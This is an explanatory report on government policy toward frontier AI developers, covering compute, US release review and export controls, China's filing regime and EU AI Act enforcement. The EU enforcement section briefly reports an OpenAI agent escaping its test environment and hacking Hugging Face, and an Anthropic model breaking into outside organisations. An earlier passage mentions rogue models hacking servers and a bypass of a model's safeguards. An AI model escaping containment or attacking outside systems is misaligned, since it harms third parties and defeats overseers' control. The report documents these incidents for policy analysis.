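# How national governments attract and restrict frontier AI firms

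## The frontier AI firms and what governments want from them

A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the world's most capable AI models. National governments want these companies' investment, products and taxes, but they also fear what the models can do. In spring 2026 the United States blacklisted Anthropic as a national-security risk after it refused to let the military use its Claude models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, British officials drew up proposals to expand Anthropic's presence in London, including a larger office and a second stock listing, Shah reported for Reuters on April 5, citing the Financial Times.

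Many governments try to attract a firm while also restricting it. Britain hosts a growing Anthropic research office, is trying out the company's models in the public sector, and tests them through its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that works largely by voluntary agreement with developers. Anthropic described all three in one announcement. A label such as "pro-business" or "strict" leaves out most of an approach like this, so it is more useful to compare governments one policy instrument at a time.

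### Which firms, and where they are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three American companies that began as model makers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, now part of SpaceX) and several technology giants that started in other businesses, most notably Google but also Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Gul saw the contest at the very front as largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In December 2026, those three count as frontier developers on any reading of the definition, while xAI, Meta and the best Chinese firms count only on a looser one.

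China has many more developers and no obvious champion. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all have their own model families. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier. *Leading AI companies*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports a similar gap in cyber capabilities. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

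A frontier developer's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For the three leading developers, this is the United States. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, has its head office in London, but its parent company runs it from California. An importing country is one that relies on frontier models developed abroad, as nearly every country except the United States and China does.

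Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, is also mostly in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares are based on customs records, and China's is less certain because Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips amounted to roughly a third of the country's compute by the end of 2025. In an earlier count of large chip clusters, from May 2025, Epoch AI put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%, and found that Germany, Japan and France, once strong in scientific supercomputing, had become marginal.

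The developers often do not own the computers they use. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At the end of 2025, much of Anthropic's compute was on an Amazon campus in Indiana, and xAI's was mainly in two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of one of the Memphis centres. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's total.

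Offices have spread further than data centres. Anthropic (2025) announced Seoul as its third Asia-Pacific office, after Tokyo and Bengaluru. When it added Paris and Munich, Anthropic said it had tripled its staff in Europe, the Middle East and Africa within a year. OpenAI has announced offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru. These company announcements give growth rates but no totals, so they don't show how much of the workforce is abroad or how many of those staff do research.

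Customers are the most geographically spread out of all. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States. India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, out of about 800 million worldwide, which made it OpenAI's second-largest market according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. Both figures measure use, which is a poor guide to revenue when many people pay nothing.

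### Why so few countries host one

Cost explains most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $141 billion of capital raised and roughly $800 billion of compute commitments from the company's prospectus. Those commitments run over several years. For comparison, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected America's biggest technology companies together to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of the country's GDP. Even China's largest technology companies spend far less. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025.

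The leaders' sales help to pay for their next round of spending on compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $105 billion by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, and China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much. A newcomer outside the United States and China would have to match the leaders' spending without their income.

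Money is not quite all that a frontier firm needs, though. In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released its first model, LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there reflects price as well as quality, but the case suggests that a rich technology company can get close to the frontier without American hardware. If the United States has 72% of compute and China 10%, all other countries together have about 18%, which is more than China. Yet *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. The other 18% is spread across many countries, and much of it probably belongs to American cloud companies or is used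 for other work. These countries lack a firm of their own that has the money, engineers and chips in one place.

### Headquarters and territory

A country can have a stake in the AI industry because a firm has its headquarters there or because the work happens there, and a firm's headquarters and its work are often in different countries. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to chip design to data centre capacity, and records which countries hold a position in each. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland account for nine positions, while production and operations on Swiss territory account for one. Vietnam's own firms hold only one position, but work done in the country accounts for four, including assembling and testing chips for other companies.

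The counts measure breadth but are a poor guide to importance, because several firms that supply the same element count as one position, and a minor input counts as much as an irreplaceable one. The distinction between kinds of link matters for policy because each gives a government different powers. A headquarters puts the company, its directors and its records within reach of the country's law. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with its main office in San Francisco, and it had to file its *Form S-1* (2026) with the American securities regulator before it could sell shares to the public. Territory gives a government power over the physical site, including its planning permission, grid connection and taxes, and in an emergency the building itself.

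As Liu and Turobov stress, neither link by itself establishes government control. Anthropic's headquarters and most of its known compute are in the United States, yet the American government could not make the company accept the military uses it wanted without a court fight. A country with only the data centre is in a weaker position because it can switch off the machines but cannot make a foreign developer keep supplying the model that runs on them.

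Some advocates think enough compute would change this. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the continent's future, argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI compute. Nobody has yet tested this deterrent. The argument also depends on ownership. A foreign-owned data centre gives the host country some power to retaliate, but the owner still decides whom the chips serve in ordinary times.

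### What governments want

Growth is the aim ministers mention most readily, and a country can have some of it without a frontier developer. According to the BIS, which serves the world's central banks, AI firms, broadly defined to include chipmakers, made up 39% of stock-market value in South Korea in 2025, compared with 40% in the United States. In Taiwan, such firms are together worth more than twice the island's GDP.

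A government can tax sales where the customers live, but the tax on profits depends largely on where a company books them, so a country with many Claude users may collect little of it. This is one reason a government might want a firm to open a real office with senior staff, or even list on its stock exchange, when its citizens can already use the product.

Military and cyber advantage matters most to the two home governments. The Atlantic Council (2026) noted that AI use had been confirmed in at least two American military operations, in Venezuela and Iran. Brookings describes a long effort by China's military and security agencies to use AI for attack and defence. Importing countries share this interest, but they also worry that a dispute with Washington could cut off the models their companies and ministries rely on. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that growing unease among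 America's traditional partners about relying on American technology could increase demand for suppliers elsewhere.

Public safety became a higher priority for governments during 2026. *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) describes a debate that intensified after rogue models hacked into servers and safety researchers resigned from leading companies, and reports that American lawmakers were discussing a mandatory "kill switch". The dangers it lists include bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, mass disinformation and advanced weapons.

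These aims conflict. A rule that restricts a dangerous model also restricts its sales, and a firm may open its next office in a country without the rule. Experts who spoke to Chee and colleagues said that safety need not slow innovation and pointed to aviation, where common standards and a large industry developed together. That may be true in the long run, but it is less helpful to a minister who has to decide this year whether to delay a release.

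A home government faces a sharper conflict between keeping its lead and letting its firms sell abroad. Each restriction on foreign users protects the lead but loses the developers customers, and it gives allies the reason to look elsewhere that CNAS described. The firms take sides. Anthropic, for example, has urged Washington to tighten controls on the compute that reaches Chinese labs, so that democracies hold a commanding lead by 2028. Its security argument may be right, but Anthropic also competes with those labs.

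Countries that import AI face a different trade-off, between growth and secure access. A foreign company's data centre brings construction work and perhaps faster service, but it can deepen the dependence on foreign firms that the government hopes to reduce. Funding a domestic rival reduces that dependence but leaves the country with weaker models for some years, and possibly permanently.

### The instruments

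Governments pursue these aims with six main instruments:

- Release approval: officials test a model before the public can use it, and in some systems the developer needs their consent.
- Legal duties: the law obliges developers to do things such as assess risks, report incidents or publish information.
- Access rules: a government decides which foreign users and governments may have a model, or the chips behind it.
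- Contracts: a government buys a firm's products, or shuts the firm out of public work.
- Investment offers: a government offers sites, power, tax relief or capital to a foreign firm that expands in the country.
- Support for domestic developers: a government gives money, compute or guaranteed orders to the country's own model makers.

Liu and Turobov sort policies differently, by whether a document funds, restricts, monitors, requires or facilitates an activity, or merely aspires to it. The last category is useful because national AI strategies contain many goals with no means attached. A stated ambition to lead in AI places no duty on a developer and offers it nothing. Their categories do not always match the six instruments. For example, Liu and Turobov count procurement as funding, but a government can also use a public contract to threaten a frontier developer, because it can take the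 contract away.

Home governments and importing countries have different policy tools because they have power over different things. Release approval and access rules work best for a government that can enforce them against the developer before the model is released. A company whose directors, engineers and chips are mostly in the United States cannot easily avoid an American order, wherever its customers live. An importing country can keep a model out of its own market, but by then the model exists and people elsewhere are using it. Any government can sign a contract with a developer, but few buy enough that losing their business would matter much to the company.

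Importing countries therefore rely on the other three: attaching legal duties to the right to sell, making offers to firms, and paying for an alternative. Home governments use these too but depend on them less. Britain falls between the two groups. It is an importing country, but it has Google DeepMind's head office and a testing institute that gets access to models by agreement with developers.

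An importing country's main bargaining tool is access to its market, but most national markets are a small share of the world total. Even India had only about one in eight of ChatGPT's weekly users in early 2026. The European Union addresses this by writing one AI law for all 27 of its members, so a developer unwilling to comply would have to give up the entire bloc.

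## Government approval before a model is released: the United States and China

Release approval works best for the government of the country where a firm is based. In 2026, the United States and China both examined some models before the public could use them, but in very different ways.

Under licensing in the strict sense, nobody may release a certain kind of product until an authority consents. The authority can refuse, attach conditions or punish a firm that goes ahead anyway. Under voluntary review, a developer chooses to hand over its model. Officials can test it, report what they find and ask for changes or a delay, but they have no legal power to stop the release if the developer declines. Under de facto licensing, no law requires official consent, but firms need it in practice, usually because the government can hurt them in some other way. Officials then have much of a licensing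 authority's power without the usual safeguards, such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

At the start of 2026, the United States was far from requiring government approval before a model's release. It moved to voluntary review in the spring, and by the end of June many observers saw its policy as de facto licensing.

### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The company kept it from the public and gave it to vetted organisations through Project Glasswing, mainly for defensive work. The US government responded quickly. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House's cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to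 test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. People at the top AI companies told Axios they were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2 after postponing an earlier version in May. The signed order allows 30 days for voluntary review, down from 90 in the earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

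The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out three steps. Officials first build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days. They may also work with it to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

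The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although many summaries of the order describe them as 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means only that the section creates no licensing power, so the clause is narrower than the promise critics later accused the administration of breaking. Agencies can still use powers they already have under other laws, which a later section expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of these existing powers ten days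 after the order was signed.

### The directive of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreigners on Anthropic's staff in the United States.

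The letter was an export control, a rule that requires a government licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Export controls usually work through published lists of goods and destinations, but this one was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a single company that it needs a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to the law firm's clients, called it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

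Anthropic responded to the ban on foreign users by turning both models off for everyone worldwide, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban covered Canadians visiting Chicago as well as those at home in Toronto. Many companies had also built the models into their own software, where an employee of any nationality might set off a request without knowing it. Anthropic left its older models running. The shutdown affected even the NSA, which had been using the latest Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

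The stated concern was security. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, which let the model do cybersecurity work it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same evening, that the letter gave no specifics. It argued that the finding was minor, that other public models could do the same things, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but others could check its later account, which named several weaker models, including some from other developers, that had reproduced the results.

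Officials have given more than one reason for the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. That reason would apply even if the safeguards were perfect. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, gave Congress a more general reason, testifying that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (reported by S&P Global, 2026). He added that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had done the evaluation, and that other departments had not reviewed the letter because the procedure did not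 require it.

### Was it legal?

The letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

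The second is a rule about particular countries' spies, which hardly explains a ban covering every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds, although the law firm thought the models' reported abilities gave the Commerce Department a factual basis for its fears.

A more basic question is whether using a model counts as an export at all. A user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the developer's computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export control. Congress was considering a bill to cover it, which suggests that lawmakers thought existing law did not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers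 the government's best reply, that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, so access gives away the technology. The essay finds this reply weak because engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

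One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Before the directive, Just Security had argued that courts would immediately block any permit system that lacked a plausible statutory basis. That may be right about a permanent system, but an order can have its effect before a court rules on it. This one kept a major product off the market for almost three weeks.

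### How Anthropic got its models back

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. In a June 26 letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. Around 100 organisations regained access, and Anthropic described them as American bodies that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

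On June 30 the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were also that strong, the case for the shutdown looks weaker, though the only public account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic.

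Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint work with the government. Lutnick's letter recorded a commitment to work on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, the Reuters reporters who saw it. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments".

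That last condition matters greatly to the licensing question. Early access is voluntary under the executive order, but for Anthropic it had become part of a deal, and the company risked losing its best products if it broke that deal.

### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

Before the release of GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch.

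OpenAI agreed. On June 26, the day some organisations got Mythos 5 back, it opened a limited preview and told the government who was taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported, citing The Information, that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. The criteria were unclear. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including people who defend computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a wider release.

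CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI held more meetings with officials. On July 7 the administration gave OpenAI the "green light," as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called it, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after a 13-day delay. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

There is no single public list of trusted partners. The June 26 letter named the organisations cleared for Mythos 5, OpenAI had a separate group for GPT-5.6, and the executive order provides for developers and officials to choose future partners together. A place on such a list is valuable because a bank or software company that gets a strong model two weeks before its competitors can repair its systems earlier, and perhaps build products earlier too.

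### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they roughly met the deadline. On August 4, the administration showed the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a few others but said it would not publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The order had already made the capability test classified. Withholding the framework also kept the covered models, the thresholds and the trusted partners secret, according to Fortune (2026).

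The secrecy could discourage companies from joining the scheme, which is voluntary. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) quoted industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing might not opt in because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

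The executive order makes no exception for open-weight models. Absences from a briefing have encouraged the idea that the framework exempts these models, but attendance is poor evidence of what the document covers. The order's logic would, if anything, favour stricter review of them, because a developer can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

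The framework is finished and, on its face, voluntary. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. As far as is publicly known, the framework was still unpublished and these questions were still unanswered in early December.

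A second arrangement, which is public, has since received much of the news coverage. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal safety controls, an external auditor to check them and a board committee to read the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". According to the accord, some of these steps might later become law.

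In December the companies accepted deadlines of December 31, 2026, for hiring auditors and setting up internal safety-monitoring teams, and January 31, 2027, for putting minimum standards for technical controls in place. As Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of these commitments gives officials a say over when a model is released, so the accord neither replaces the August framework nor clarifies how it works.

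### Does this amount to licensing?

A fair test of whether the process is voluntary is what happens to a developer that releases a powerful model against the government's wishes. In the only case, if the official who spoke to Axios was right, the administration asked Anthropic to wait, Anthropic went ahead, and three days later it had to withdraw the product. The next developer asked to wait did so until it was cleared. Kessler removed most of the remaining doubt in July, when a congressman asked him what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

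The arrangement in June and early July was therefore de facto licensing. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, called the order a de facto preapproval regime. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left, made substantially the same argument. (Conner wrote both that article and the October one, so they are not independent sources.) Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) concluded from the request to OpenAI that the government was setting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

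There is less evidence for the months since. Both known cases fall within four weeks, and because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether later launches needed anyone's consent or only followed a courtesy briefing. The power also has a technical limit. An export control restricts access by foreigners, and this one cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not tell its American and foreign users apart. A developer that verified nationality could obey the same order and keep serving Americans, whereas a true licensing authority could stop the domestic release too. The threat would still be serious, because the developer would lose its foreign customers, who account for most of Anthropic's consumer use.

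The strongest objection is legal. Congress has not given anyone the power to approve AI models, and the administration relied on a trade statute instead. Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to all of them. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

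Secrecy makes the legal problem worse because a developer cannot show that it met a standard it has never seen. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico, as reported by PYMNTS. Secrecy also leaves room for favouritism. Conner imagines officials giving one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other, or holding back one company's model while a competitor with ties to the president's family goes ahead. Nobody has shown that either has happened. The closest thing to evidence of favouritism is the treatment of Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already declared a supply-chain risk. But that treatment may not reflect a grudge, because OpenAI accepted the government's request before launch and Anthropic, by the official's account, did not.

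The administration bases its case for early access on cyber risk. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them helps attackers on the day it comes out. A few weeks' head start lets the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids patch their systems first, so the executive order pairs early access with a clearinghouse for newly found flaws. Officials also deny that they run a licensing system. The order disclaims one, and Trump promised in September never to stifle the technology's growth. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected the government to write more rules on releases.

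The argument for a head start is good, and it fits the GPT-5.6 case. It fits the June 12 directive less well, because that order took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant to help, and two weeks passed before some of them got it back. A head start is also worth less if similar abilities will soon appear elsewhere. Nextgov noted that Chinese open-source models were beginning to show them. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Thomas and colleagues that it was unclear how the administration would handle Chinese models in the American market that were equally dangerous and had weaker safeguards.

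Few of the critics think the government should have no power to stop a release. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. The disagreement is mostly about who should hold the power and what rules should bind them.

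### China's registration system

China has required government approval before release since 2023, and the basic rules are public. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services that year, and they took effect on August 15. Under Article 17, a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers almost any chatbot open to the public.

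China's procedure is formally called *bei'an*, which means filing for the record. Chinese law distinguishes filing from permission, but in practice the procedure is closer to permission. A provider submits its documents and test results to its provincial cyberspace office, which examines them and passes them to the national administration in Beijing. The provider waits for a registration number before it opens the service to the public. An app that builds on a registered model can go through a lighter local procedure. As in the United States, the system is stricter than its name, but in China the duty to file is written down and applies to every provider of such services.

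The provider runs the tests itself or hires someone else to run them. China's cybersecurity standards committee set the pass marks in a document published in February 2024, and a national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, starting with threats to "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of individual rights. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set, which includes questions about Chinese politics, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

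The NSA's benchmark measures what a model could do to a computer network, while the Chinese assessment mostly covers what a chatbot tells its users and what went into its training data. China's measures apply only once a company offers a model to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could run a very capable hacking model internally without registering it under these rules. The American order, by contrast, invites developers to submit models that are still under development.

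Registration has not suppressed domestic competition. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. Foreign developers face a much higher barrier. The measures cover services offered from abroad to the mainland public, and Article 20 lets the administration have other agencies block those that do not comply. The 2024 document also told providers who build on another company's foundation model to use a registered one, so foreign developers could not reach the public indirectly by supplying an unregistered model to a Chinese app. OpenAI and Anthropic, for their part, do not offer their services in mainland China.

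The 2023 measures are still called interim, and China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a looser aim of legislating for the healthy development of AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It adds no approval step for developers, so the 2023 measures still govern whether a chatbot can be released to the public.

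## Legal duties on developers: the European Union, South Korea, Japan and the American states

Most governments that regulate frontier models let companies release them without prior approval. The law instead requires developers to test their models, document the results, reduce the worst risks, report serious failures and take responsibility for them. A Chinese chatbot provider must wait for its registration number before launching, whereas a provider in the European Union that skipped its risk assessment could launch and not hear from an investigator until months later. The weakness of this approach is that the company with the most to gain from a release is the first to judge whether it is safe.

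### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Most of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring or border control. A separate chapter sets two tiers of rules for general-purpose models, regardless of who uses them or for what purpose.

The lower tier applies to every provider. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers must keep documentation for the authorities and companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models fall into the upper tier.

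The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model is in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in total. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters passes the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens.

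Compute is a rough measure of danger, because better methods let developers get the same abilities with less of it. The law therefore lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and lets the Commission designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. *Article 51*, as amended in July 2026 and published on the European Commission's website, also requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The threshold is still 10^25, although Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025.

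Article 55 also requires providers in the upper tier to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and intrusion. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it, so the notice can be due well before release.

The Act contains little about how to do any of this. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the upper tier. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework stating which risks it will accept and how it will measure them. By the time it releases a new model, it sends a report on that model to the AI Office,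 the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In most cases it also has outside evaluators test the model.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still comply with the law and show by some other route that it does. The Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information.

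### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, changed little for frontier developers, though it is sometimes described as a retreat from the AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and this ban took effect on December 2, 2026.

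The amendment did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the date on which the Commission could start enforcing them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the amendment also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI products whose maker built the underlying model, including most leading chatbots.

Models on the market before August 2025 need not comply until August 2027, but frontier developers have replaced nearly all of their flagship models since August 2025.

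### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had to comply since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, gain access to a model and its source code for testing, and order a company to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict sales of a model that has already been released, or withdraw or recall it, though the EU has never done so.

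The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculated that the maximum for Google's parent company would exceed €9 billion. The Commission imposes the fines itself, which avoids a problem with the EU's privacy law, which regulators in 27 countries have enforced at different speeds.

To close an investigation, a company can also offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. A regulation on procedure followed on August 10. It covers matters including the choice of outside experts and a company's right to respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

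The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as a routine check of the whole industry. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of systemic-risk models also got questions about Article 55, the lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

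The AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

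Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So four months after the powers began, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or fine against any frontier developer under these rules.

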